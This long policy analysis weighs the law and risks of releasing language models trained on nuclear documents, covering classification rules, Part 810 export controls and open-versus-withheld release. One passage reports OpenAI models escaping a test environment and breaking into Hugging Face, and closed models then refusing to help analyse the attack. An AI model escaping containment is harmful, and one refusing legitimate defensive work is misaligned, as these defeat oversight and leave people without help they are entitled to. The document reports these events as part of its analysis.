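The classification rule could expire. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed expiry dates for many of the department's regulations, including this one. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew a direct final rule that would have made the change faster, and the ordinary proposal was still pending in July. If the classification rule lapsed, the definition of Restricted Data would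 remain in the Act, but developers would lose the presumptions and procedures that narrow that definition.

### Controlled but unclassified text

Three US labels cover nuclear text that is sensitive but not secret. The Department of Energy applies the first, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, describes it as information that is not Restricted Data but could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Readers need training and an authorised purpose, but not a security clearance. The legal test is whether disclosure could significantly harm public safety or national security by making illegal weapon production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

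The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees Safeguards Information, which concerns the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials. A plant's detailed security plan is a typical example. The Atomic Energy Act restricts this information, as it does the Department of Energy's category, and people who disclose it can face penalties.

The commission's other label, Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information, comes from agency policy. It covers company secrets, personal details and less sensitive security information, and the commission has since moved it into a government-wide scheme. The label mainly binds the commission's own staff and contractors, although separate laws may protect the same text.

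These categories matter most to developers who work with plant operators. A model trained on public regulatory files should contain none of this material unless someone released it by mistake, but a model trained on a plant's own databases could easily contain some. The developer could not publish that training text, because anonymous readers have neither the required training nor an authorised purpose. None of the tests clearly settles whether the developer may publish the weights, but doing so would carry considerable legal risk because the model may repeat the text.

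### Part 810

Part 810 is the Department of Energy's rule on exporting unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. It applies to anyone under US jurisdiction and covers knowledge as well as documents. The department's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) defines "technology" as technical data or assistance needed to develop, produce or use certain nuclear facilities and equipment. Assistance includes training, consulting and the use of computer codes.

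Exporters need either a general or a specific authorisation. A general authorisation covers most technology for a list of approved countries, so a company can send reactor designs to France and report it afterwards. The Secretary of Energy grants specific authorisations case by case for all other exports, including enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology sent to any country.

An export can also happen inside the United States. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* treats showing reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in an American office as an export to China. So a laboratory that keeps a nuclear model on its internal network may still need permission before some of its staff use it.

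Part 810 and the classification rule treat some subjects quite differently, as the table shows.

| Subject | Starting point under the classification rule | Unpublished technology under Part 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and milling | Uranium and its ores: unclassified | Not covered |
| Civil power reactors | Unclassified | Covered; general authorisation for listed countries |
| Reprocessing | Unclassified, unless it reveals secret production rates or stocks | Specific authorisation for every country |
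| Enrichment | General descriptions unclassified; details of critical steps Restricted Data | Specific authorisation for every country |
| Magnetic fusion | Unclassified | Not covered |

The gap between secrecy law and export law is clearest for reprocessing. A report on reprocessing may contain no secrets and still need the Secretary of Energy's approval before a foreign reader can see it.

Part 810 has two exemptions that matter for language models trained on nuclear text. The first covers information that is already public or prepared for publication. The second covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A university study qualifies even if a company pays for it, but not if the company can remove its trade secrets from the results before publication.

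Public abstracts and regulatory files are therefore exempt as text, but it is less certain that weights trained on them are. One of the department's frequently asked questions covers a similar case, in which a company wants to give a foreign customer seminars based on published material from the regulator's databases. The department answers that the published material is outside Part 810, but that an unpublished interpretation or analysis of it may not be. A chatbot's answer to an engineer could be seen as that kind of analysis.

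One good argument for exempting open weights is that, once published, they are as public as the text. Another is that many nuclear models may not be "technology" at all. An encoder that sorts abstracts by subject, for example, is hardly necessary for building or running a reactor, but a generative model that works through a plant's design problems is closer to consulting. The department wrote its guidance in 2016 and last added dated questions in 2019, before anyone had built the nuclear models described here, so neither document resolves whether open weights are exempt.

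The public-information exemption may fit a model that anyone can download better than one that a laboratory gives only to approved users. The department's guidance treats information as non-public if it is available only from the seller and the buyer needs permission to share it. NukeLM's weights, which people must request by email, could therefore need more export checks than FERMI's, even though both models were trained on public text.

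Developers can ask the Department of Energy whether a release falls within Part 810, and a cautious developer of a generative model has good reason to do so. The department normally answers in about 30 days, but only a written interpretation from its General Counsel is binding, unless the Secretary authorises otherwise in writing.

### A model trained on mixed text

Suppose a US laboratory continues training a base model on text that is half published abstracts and half the laboratory's own unpublished reports related to enrichment. It wants to post the weights on a public website.

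The laboratory would first have to deal with classification. Fuel-cycle information is presumed unclassified, but enrichment technology is an exception, so the reports may contain Restricted Data. The department would have to review them before any public release, and until then the laboratory must protect them as if they were secret. If a report turned out to contain Restricted Data, training a model on it using an ordinary computer would already have been a security breach.

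If the reports are unclassified, Part 810 still applies to them. The public-information exemption does not cover them because they are unpublished. They might count as fundamental research, but only if the laboratory would ordinarily publish such results, and then it could publish the reports first.

A model trained partly on public text can still be subject to export control. Some export rules ignore controlled content below a certain percentage, but the Department of Energy rejects such a threshold for Part 810. It looks at the facts of each case, including how significant the technology is for producing special nuclear material and who will receive it. A model trained on 1% enrichment text could therefore raise the same issue as one trained on 50%.

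Posting a model on a public website also makes export permission almost impossible to obtain. Exporting enrichment technology requires a specific authorisation for every destination, which can involve assurances from the recipient's government, and nobody can give assurances about unknown people who download a file.

The laboratory's best defence would be that the weights are not technical data, because the model learned the vocabulary of enrichment without retaining anything useful from the reports. Whether that defence holds depends partly on how much of the training text a user can recover from the model, and it would be risky to post the weights before finding out. The Department of Energy can impose civil fines (the maximum was $112,131 in 2022 and rises with inflation), and wilful violations can lead to prison. A laboratory that discovered a mistake should report it within 30 days,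 but it could not recall the copies.

A simpler solution is to train two models. The laboratory could publish the one trained on abstracts and keep the other in-house, though it would still have to check which foreign nationals on its staff may use the internal model. The classification rule similarly recommends that authors put the secret parts of a document in a separate addendum when public access is important.

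### Export controls on weights and pending bills

The Commerce Department has written export rules specifically for model weights, but it aimed them at much larger models. In January 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which created a new control category for weights and warned cloud companies to watch for foreign customers training such models on their computers. The category covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

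Nuclear models are nowhere near that threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. For the 27-billion-weight version of AtomicGPT, one pass through its 50 million tokens comes to:

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) ≈ 8 × 10^18 operations

The threshold is about 12 million times this amount. Google trained the base model, Gemma 3, on about 14 trillion tokens, which by the same estimate took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, still less than one-fortieth of the threshold. The rule did not cover open weights in any case.

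In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A similar rule could return, but one based on computing power would miss small models trained on nuclear text, even if that text were highly sensitive.

Proposals in Congress also focus on the most advanced systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The bills probably wouldn't cover a small model just because it was trained on nuclear text, but they might cover the base model if nuclear developers began to build on frontier systems.

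The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would restrict federal agencies' use of AI models from China and other rival states. Under such a law, a US agency might be unable to use the version of AtomicGPT based on Alibaba's Qwen. The restriction would depend on where the base model came from, not on the nuclear training text, and it would not stop KAERI from publishing the weights.

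### Other countries

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are the closest thing to a common international standard. They exempt basic scientific research and technology in the public domain, which they define as technology available without restrictions on its further distribution. Copyright alone does not remove the exemption. Weights released under Apache 2.0 easily fit this definition, but weights under a licence that forbids redistribution would not. The guidelines have no legal force until a member state puts them into its own law, and they do not specify how to treat a model trained on controlled text.

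The European Union follows the same approach. Its dual-use regulation controls nuclear technology made available electronically outside the EU, with exemptions for public-domain information and basic research. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, based largely on scale. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer who modifies a model takes on those duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. By the estimate above, AtomicGPT's extra training used less than one part in 200,000 of the original computation.

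South Korea requires permits for exports of strategic technology, and its Nuclear Safety and Security Commission handles the nuclear ones. International exemptions cover public text like AtomicGPT's sources. The internal reports used for KAERI-GPT would need checking, and some might also contain US technology. In 2022 the US company Westinghouse sued its South Korean competitors, claiming that their reactor design included technology subject to Part 810. A US court dismissed the case because private companies cannot enforce the rule, and the companies settled in 2025. A South Korean institute that trained a model on reactor reports might therefore need to consider US export law as well as South Korean law.

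India relies more on government orders. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1962 allowed the central government to restrict the disclosure of nuclear information, and the law that replaced it in December 2025 keeps a similar power. India also controls exports of listed nuclear technology. These rules would matter for NukeBERT if an order or export restriction covered its training documents from the Indira Gandhi Centre.

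## The case for open release

When the law allows a release, developers still have to decide whether it would do enough good to be worthwhile. Supporters of open release range from academic researchers to chip makers, and they don't all agree on what should be published.

### Research

Jain and colleagues made the research case for open release when they introduced NukeBERT. They pointed out that medical researchers had already built shared datasets and pre-trained models, which made it easier for new teams to start. Nuclear researchers had neither a large training corpus nor a standard test. The training data for BioBERT, a medical model of the same type, contained 18 billion words of medical text, more than 2,000 times as many as the NukeBERT team could collect. They hoped that publishing their data, code and weights would attract more researchers to the field.

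Later projects suggest that sharing is valuable. Burke and colleagues compared NukeLM with three models that anyone could download, but not with NukeBERT, because they could not confirm that it was available. Comparing NukeLM with NukeBERT might have shown whether Indian reactor reports or American abstracts made better training text. By contrast, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published its NuclearQA test, and Yeom and Yu used it to evaluate their models in South Korea.

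Open weights also let outsiders check results. Burke and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat their main training runs, although they thought the large dataset made it unlikely that NukeLM's lead was due to chance. Another team with the weights could test this by repeating only the last stage of training, which needs much less computing power than the continued pre-training before it.

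Atomic Canyon had a more practical reason to build and share a model. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the company found that commercial AI models handled nuclear jargon poorly. The laboratory's researchers are now exploring ways to combine the open FERMI models with generative ones. Because they are Atomic Canyon's partners, they could probably have done this without a public release. Work by a team unconnected to the company would be better evidence that open release helps.

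### Running a model in-house

Yeom and Yu write that nuclear research institutes in general, not just KAERI, ban commercial chatbots. An institute with such a ban can use a language model on its internal documents only if it can run the weights on its own computers. KAERI was able to build KAERI-GPT because another developer had published the weights of Exaone4-32B.

The operator of a hosted service can also refuse a request. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models then refused, on security grounds, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. Hugging Face instead used open models that it could run itself. A safeguards analyst who asks about reprocessing might get a similar refusal, because AI companies train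 their models to be cautious about nuclear topics.

Both examples support publishing the weights of general-purpose models, but neither depends on publishing a model trained on nuclear reports. KAERI took an open base model, trained it on its own documents and kept the result private. Releasing a nuclear-trained model matters more to an institute that has the same security rules but lacks the staff or computers to train one, because it could run AtomicGPT or FERMI without further training.

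### Benefits in plants

Diablo Canyon is the best-documented plant. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), installed Atomic Canyon's search software. Finding documents matters for safety as well as cost, because engineers investigating a faulty part need its full history. The claims in the table come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*, Utility Dive, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

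| Claim | Who made it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff probably spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents | PG&E | Estimate of the problem, not of a saving |
| A problem with one valve led to a six-month investigation | PG&E | One past case |
| The software will cut search times from hours to seconds | PG&E | Goal |
| Productivity has already risen in certain areas | PG&E | Early impression, with no figure |
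| The software will bring significant cost savings | PG&E and Atomic Canyon | Forecast from before installation |
| The industry cannot expand as planned without generative AI | Atomic Canyon | Vendor's opinion |

None of these is a measured saving. Even the 15,000 hours is only about a year's work for seven or eight full-time employees, and a search tool could save only part of it, because staff would still have to read what they found. The plant also limits what the software may do. In The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), a PG&E vice-president likens it to a "copilot" and rules out using it as a "decision-maker".

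The evidence from elsewhere is also thin. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that claim from an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She works for a user of the technology rather than a seller, but she was describing her own agency's programme. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article, describes the results at nuclear utilities as mixed. This carries some weight because sponsored articles rarely undersell a technology.

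These benefits depend very little on open release. Diablo Canyon's software and the industry assistant NIVA are both closed products, and NIVA also draws on private operating records, according to Axios. The open FERMI weights do help others, because a foreign utility or a rival company could use them to build a search tool for its own records without repeating Atomic Canyon's work on a supercomputer.

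### Finding undeclared nuclear work

The same kinds of model can help the people who look for secret weapons programmes. In 2020 the IAEA applied safeguards in 183 countries and at more than 700 facilities. Research papers can contain signs of undeclared nuclear work, but analysts have far more papers than they can read. ESARDA (2021), a European association for safeguards research, published a special issue of its bulletin with two studies from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on using language models for this work.

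In the NukeLM study, Burke and colleagues added a small layer to NukeLM that converts its output for each abstract into a probability that the abstract concerns the nuclear fuel cycle. They trained this classifier on abstracts they had labelled with the help of the IAEA's Physical Model. An analyst can start with the papers the classifier selects.

Recall, the share of relevant papers that the classifier finds, matters most for this use. It was 77.2% for the base model and 80.4% for NukeLM. Precision, the share of selected papers that are relevant, rose from 80.0% to 82.7%. In a collection with 23,268 relevant abstracts, the number in the team's labelled set, NukeLM would find about 735 more of them than the base model and select about 600 fewer irrelevant ones, but it would still miss nearly 4,600 relevant ones.

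Finding papers about the fuel cycle is only a first step towards finding undeclared work. Burke and colleagues did not test NukeLM on a known case of concealment, and all their abstracts came from a US government database. They also trained the classifier on labels that marked papers on materials science and military technology as irrelevant, although a state's undeclared work might well appear under those headings. They suggested that future versions add other languages, which the IAEA would certainly need.

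Analysts have to trace every claim to a source document, which takes a lot of time. The other study, *Artificial Judgement Assistance from teXt (AJAX)* (Wilson, Duskin and colleagues, 2021), tested whether a language model could answer factual questions and whether software could then find a document to support the answer.

The researchers needed facts that the model could not already know, so they made some up. They took a public set of more than 20,000 rows of encyclopedia text and inserted sentences linking a person or place to an item. Some of the items came from published lists of controlled nuclear goods, and others were drug-making terms or nonsense. They then trained BERT on the altered text and tested it on sentences with a word missing. When the missing word was the place where a certain component was made, the trained model predicted "Boston", the invented location, with a probability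 of 84%. The ordinary BERT's top prediction was "Mt", with 13%.

The trained model gave the right answer in all six examples that Wilson and colleagues list. Its recall did not get worse when they added distracting sentences that mentioned an item without a person or place. But how they asked the questions made a large difference. The best method combined the answers to several versions of a question and then subtracted the ordinary model's guesses.

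To find supporting evidence, the software compared each question with a set of paragraphs and picked the closest match. The table shows the share of questions for which that paragraph contained the answer.

| Method | Original text (182 questions) | Text with invented facts (85 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, giving more weight to rare words | 91% | 100% |
| BERT | 74% | 27% |
| Sentence-BERT, a version built to compare sentences | 91% | 82% |

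The simplest method, which does not use a language model, did at least as well as the others on both tests. The second test was also fairly easy. Each question had 32 correct paragraphs among 160, so random picks would have been right 20% of the time, and BERT did little better. Wilson and colleagues expected the task to be much harder with the full collection. Their method also only finds a paragraph that supports an answer. It cannot prove that the model learned the answer there.

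AJAX is therefore an early demonstration using invented facts rather than a working tool for inspectors. It also complicates the case for open release, because a model that can reproduce planted facts for an analyst might do the same with sensitive facts from its training text.

Both studies show that encoders could be useful to the IAEA, but the IAEA could get NukeLM by emailing a request. Open weights would do more for people with less standing, such as university researchers or independent groups that monitor nuclear programmes from public sources, because a laboratory might refuse or ignore their requests.

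### Fairness

Supporters of open release can also appeal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Non-aligned states, most of them developing countries, have long cited this article when objecting to suppliers' export controls.

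A model trained on reactor safety documents fits the phrase "scientific and technological information" reasonably well. It could be especially useful to a country planning its first reactor with no archive of its own. Closed services like NIVA don't help that country, but its engineers can use FERMI and AtomicGPT on the same terms as everyone else.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require anyone to put a model on a public website. The right to peaceful use depends on keeping the treaty's promises not to make nuclear weapons or help others get them. A supplier could meet its duty to exchange information by giving the model to a foreign regulator or university. Publishing the weights goes further than the treaty requires, because they also reach states that never joined it, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, and people who act for no state.

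A simpler argument is that the public helped pay for these models. American taxpayers funded the abstracts used to train NukeLM and the supercomputer time used to train FERMI. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, cites the public data and computing as reasons for sharing FERMI. This argument is strongest for text that the government has already published, because taxpayers also pay for classified research and few people think this entitles them to read it.

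Plants could also come to depend on a few suppliers. Industry groups held a competition to choose who would build NIVA and selected Atomic Canyon, which now hopes to win contracts with individual plants. A plant that relies on one company's assistant may find it hard to switch if the price rises or the company fails. Open search models make it easier for a competitor to offer a replacement, although the competitor would still need access to the industry's private records.

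### The July 2026 letter

Technology companies made a similar argument about supplier dependence, on a much larger scale, in an open letter of July 24, 2026. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google, OpenAI and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic did not. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, puts the total at more than 270 by August 3.

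The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the same main arguments. The signatories want organisations to be able to adapt models, keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one provider. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, while open ones let many people find and fix weaknesses. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not think this justifies a ban.

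Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of AI would increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in Atomic Canyon, whose nuclear AI software at Diablo Canyon runs on Nvidia's platform. Hugging Face hosts the models that others publish. Google and OpenAI signed even though they mainly sell closed models, so commercial interest does not explain every signature. Anthropic also sells closed models and has an interest in there being fewer open ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them.

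The letter came a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the best American ones. Officials in Washington were considering restrictions at the time. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open models.

The signatories do not mention nuclear models, and no nuclear plant operator, regulator or research institute is on the August list. Some of their reasoning also applies less well to nuclear text. They compare open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and developers fix them. If outsiders found a controlled report in a nuclear model, the developer could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would still contain the report, and people would learn from the discovery where to look.

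The argument that defenders need openly released models is weaker for nuclear technology than for cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has to defend itself against cyberattacks, so approving each one that needs a strong model would be impractical. Far fewer people look for undeclared nuclear programmes, and many of them work for the IAEA or a government, so a laboratory could realistically give most of them access without publishing the weights.

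### How much of this requires open nuclear weights

One objection is that most of these benefits do not require publishing a sensitive model. Searching documents and sorting research papers need only encoders such as NukeLM and FERMI, which were trained on public text. Institutes with confidential documents need only open base models. Researchers need shared tests, which a laboratory can publish without releasing its model.

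The objection is largely correct, but it does not count against the models developers have released. FERMI and AtomicGPT are open models trained on public text, which is the approach recommended in the objection. The objection is also compatible with open generative models like AtomicGPT, because an engineer who wants an explanation in Korean will get more from a generative model than from a search encoder.

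People still disagree about whether to publish models such as KAERI-GPT, which are trained on unpublished reports. The best argument for publishing them is that some practical knowledge exists only in those reports, and a country new to nuclear power has no other way to get it. But an institute would have to review the reports before it could safely publish a model trained on them. If the reports passed, it could usually publish them directly, and they are easier to check and cite than a chatbot's answers. It would have little reason to publish the weights of a model trained on reports that failed the review.

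Copyright is the main exception. An institute may hold thousands of journal articles that are not sensitive but that it has no right to republish. A model trained on them could pass on some of their content without distributing copies, although the law on this is still disputed. KAERI presumably has the right to publish its own reports, so supporters of openness would do better to ask for a review of those reports than for the weights of KAERI-GPT.

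## The case for withholding models and corpora

A review before release works only if the reviewers catch everything that matters, and supporters of withholding doubt that they will. US officials have several times cleared nuclear documents for public release and later decided that this was a mistake. Each time, they could take the documents down, but a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Supporters of withholding conclude that a model trained on nuclear reports should stay with the institution that made it, unless there is very little doubt that the reports are safe to release.

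### Documents that officials withdrew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down its website in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, and reviewed thousands of documents. It later reported that it had removed more than 1,000 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2004), none of which was classified. The commission had considered them harmless when it published them, but the attacks changed its view of who might use them.

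In a letter to Edward Markey, a member of Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) listed the types of document that it did not restore to public access. Many were about particular plants, including emergency plans, inspection notebooks and documents giving a facility's coordinates. The letter also explains why the commission closed ADAMS, its document database, to the public in October 2004. Staff had learned that files on research reactors and on organisations licensed to hold radioactive material might help terrorists. They had no quick way to remove only those files, so they closed the whole database and planned to reopen it in stages.

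Atomic Canyon later trained the FERMI models on ADAMS. If the commission found another sensitive file there, it could remove the file from the database, but downloaded copies of the FERMI weights would stay the same. The consequences would probably be minor, because FERMI ranks documents and does not write answers. A generative model trained on the same 53 million pages would be a more serious problem.

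Reviewers can also miss text that should have stayed secret. In the 1990s US agencies declassified large numbers of old records, and Congress then required the Department of Energy to report any nuclear secrets released by mistake. By its first report, the Department of Energy (1999) had audited about 948,000 pages and found documents totalling about 14,890 pages that contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. Formerly Restricted Data mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and, despite its name, is still classified.

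The work continued for years. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes figures from William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. By then reviewers had examined 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million and found 2,766 documents with classified content, or almost $8,000 per document. The error rate varied widely between batches, as the table shows. The smallest figure comes from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*, and the largest batch from the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007).

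| Source | Pages checked | Classified pages found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters Committee | 2.5 million | 9 | 1 in 280,000 |
| Department of Energy (2007) | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Aftergood (2006) | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |

These were mostly not nuclear research reports. The 2007 batch, for example, came from the State Department and the Army. But the figures show why an institute would struggle to check an archive by sampling. If one page in 3,400 is classified, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 pages contains none of them is:

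(1 − 1/3,400)^1,000 ≈ 75%

Classified pages cluster in a few documents, so a sample of whole documents would be even more likely to miss them than a sample of the same number of single pages. An institute could easily sample its old reports, find no classified pages and train a model on text it should never have used.

Of the 515 documents the department withdrew in 2007, 307 had wrong or inadequate markings, which may have contributed to their release. They dated from 1950 to 1966. The department believes such old documents can still be dangerous because early weapon designs are simpler and easier for a new weapon programme to use.

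Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* recounts that the office of the Director of National Intelligence began posting captured Iraqi documents on a US government website in March 2006, at the urging of several members of Congress. In April the head of a UN inspection body raised concerns about a file on chemical weapons, and the office removed it. It suspended the whole site in November, less than eight months after the launch, when *The New York Times* reported that some documents could help others develop nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors had worried about the site but had not yet warned the United States.

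In Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006), Steven Aftergood reported that the government had reviewed and cleared these documents too, but he thought the newspaper had exaggerated the danger. The basics of nuclear weapons had been public for decades, and experts had raised similar alarms over other publications, including the *Progressive* article.

These releases are good evidence that reviews fail, but there is little evidence that any of them caused harm or helped anyone build a weapon. In its 1999 report, the Department of Energy found compelling evidence in only one case that somebody had obtained and used the classified information. That person was a researcher, and the information concerned a past deployment of weapons abroad.

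### What withdrawal achieves

Withdrawing a document does not destroy every copy. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed its plant information books and emergency plans in 2001, it knew that many places around the country still held paper and microfiche copies. The NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001) explains the decision as a refusal to make the information "conveniently available". Five years later, the NRC (2006) acknowledged that various public and private collections still held a limited amount of sensitive plant information.

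Documents and weights are therefore more alike than proponents of withholding suggest, since neither disappears once people have copies. But withdrawal is more effective for documents. The commission could remove one file and keep publishing the rest, while a developer that trained a model on one report it shouldn't have used has to withdraw the whole model. People who already have the weights also keep everything the model learned, whereas readers of an archive have usually copied only a few documents.

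A generative model could also make obscure text easier to find. Burr wondered whether adversaries would really have found the "needle in the archival haystack" among millions of old pages. Before the re-review, anyone looking for a secret in those records had to know which box to open. Someone using a model trained on them might only have to ask a question, depending on how much the model retained from a rare passage.

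### Sabotage, theft and radiological devices

Arguments about nuclear models tend to focus on states that want a nuclear weapon. Supporters of withholding also have to consider people who might sabotage a plant, steal nuclear material or build a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. None of these people needs to enrich uranium or design a weapon, so they can skip the step that is hardest for a state.

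The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. This risk may be higher for a routine maintenance report than for an advanced physics thesis. Reactor physics is in textbooks around the world, so a model that explains it adds little to what an attacker could already learn. A report on one plant may describe its layout, safety systems or security arrangements, which nobody can work out from general principles.

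Draft guidance from the IAEA supports this view. *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) would replace the agency's current guide for governments and plant operators, *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015). In the draft's example, an operator may see little value in details about how a plant has set up a safety control system, while an attacker may see a weakness in them. The draft recommends protecting information according to the worst consequence of losing it, whatever value its owner places on it. An institute that asks only its reactor engineers to check a corpus may therefore miss what a security specialist would notice.

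Combining reports can add to the danger, much as unclassified facts can become classified when compiled. The draft lists a weakness in a minor system as sensitive if it indicates the same weakness in a more important one. An engineer at one plant might record such a weakness without thinking about other plants, but a model trained on the whole industry's records could connect it to records from elsewhere.

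By this standard, models trained on plant records most need withholding. AtomicGPT's glossaries and papers contain little about any particular plant's security, but NIVA, the assistant for US plants, draws on private operating records. Publishing an open-weight version of NIVA could be dangerous even if it were useless to a weapon programme.

The size of this risk is uncertain. An attacker with a good description of a plant would still have to get past its guards and barriers. Operators can change both, which would make old reports on security arrangements less useful. Reports on a plant's fixed structures stay accurate for longer because those structures are expensive to rebuild.

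### Information hazards and the need to know

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, applies this idea to its own nuclear research. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says it publishes such material only after "careful review and deliberation by domain experts", because publications on AI and nuclear threats may contain dangerous information. They may also draw attention to a danger that few people had considered, which the forum calls an attention hazard. It names attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological material as one possible misuse of AI.

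The forum's policy covers its publications, not model weights. It does not rule out publishing, but it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to release something. Supporters of withholding would argue that this burden should apply even more strongly to weights, because experts cannot read weights as they would a paper.

The IAEA draft goes further for information already known to be sensitive. Under the draft, only people who need such information for their work should have access, and organisations should keep lists of those people. Open weights cannot meet these conditions, because anyone can download them anonymously. The draft's definition of sensitive information covers information "in whatever form, including software", which is broad enough to include weights that reveal sensitive information.

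Training also removes the labels that this system relies on. The draft warns of risks when people share unlabelled information without understanding its value. A restricted report normally has markings, but a chatbot's answer based on it has none unless the developer adds them. Wrong markings may already have led officials to release secret paper records, and missing markings could lead to the same mistake with a model's answers.

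However, the draft treats accuracy and timely access as part of information security, alongside confidentiality. An accident could result if staff cannot get the information they need, so the draft prioritizes access over confidentiality where losing access would do more harm than disclosure. This is a good reason for a plant to give its own engineers a model trained on its records, but a much weaker reason to release that model to the public.

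### Giving nuclear data to AI companies

Some critics object to an earlier step, in which nuclear organisations give their data to AI companies. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make this argument in *Fission for Algorithms*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. They examine proposals to use generative AI to write nuclear licensing documents. A Microsoft proposal they quote calls for "real-time and project specific data" as well as past licensing files.

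Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies lack the expertise to recognise nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. Companies that store such data in their own cloud systems would control it, and attackers might extract it by manipulating the models. A model trained on sensitive data would also retain some of it, which users might extract from the model's answers. Guerra and Khlaaf also see a danger in the companies' growing role in nuclear power, since some companies or their executives have invested in reactor start-ups.

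Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that the benefits justify these risks. Writing a licence application is supposed to make engineers think through why a plant is safe, and generating the text does not do that. Reviewers may trust fluent text that contains small errors. Guerra and Khlaaf expect proper checking to make the work take longer than writing the text without AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission official later claimed that AI cut months off licensing reviews, but faster reviews would not show that the resulting decisions were as sound.

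*Fission for Algorithms* overstates some of the risk. Guerra and Khlaaf call the knowledge, technology and materials for power plants and weapons "analogous", but much of the information on civil reactors is public and does not solve the problem of obtaining fissile material. The study they cite on extracting training data tested image generators. They also assume that partnerships with AI companies require handing over secrets, although a plant or laboratory can run a model on its own computers. Diablo Canyon's search software, for example, runs behind the plant's firewall. The IAEA draft would let outside contractors hold sensitive information if governments controlled those contractors through contracts or national law.

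The objection to giving an AI company access to sensitive records counts strongly against publishing a model trained on them, because everyone would then have access, not just one company. But it also supports publishing the weights of general-purpose models, because published weights allowed KAERI to keep its reports away from AI companies.

### A comparison with cryptography

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secure. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

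The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued a day earlier that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but keep looking for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) warns that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the field. The companies quote her approvingly and also want the research to continue, so her disagreement with them is smaller than it may seem.

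One lesson that carries over is to restrict the dangerous finding and leave the rest of the field open. A nuclear institute would withhold particular reports, or models trained on them, and continue to publish ordinary reactor research. The companies' safeguards are harder to transfer because they depend on the companies hosting the models.

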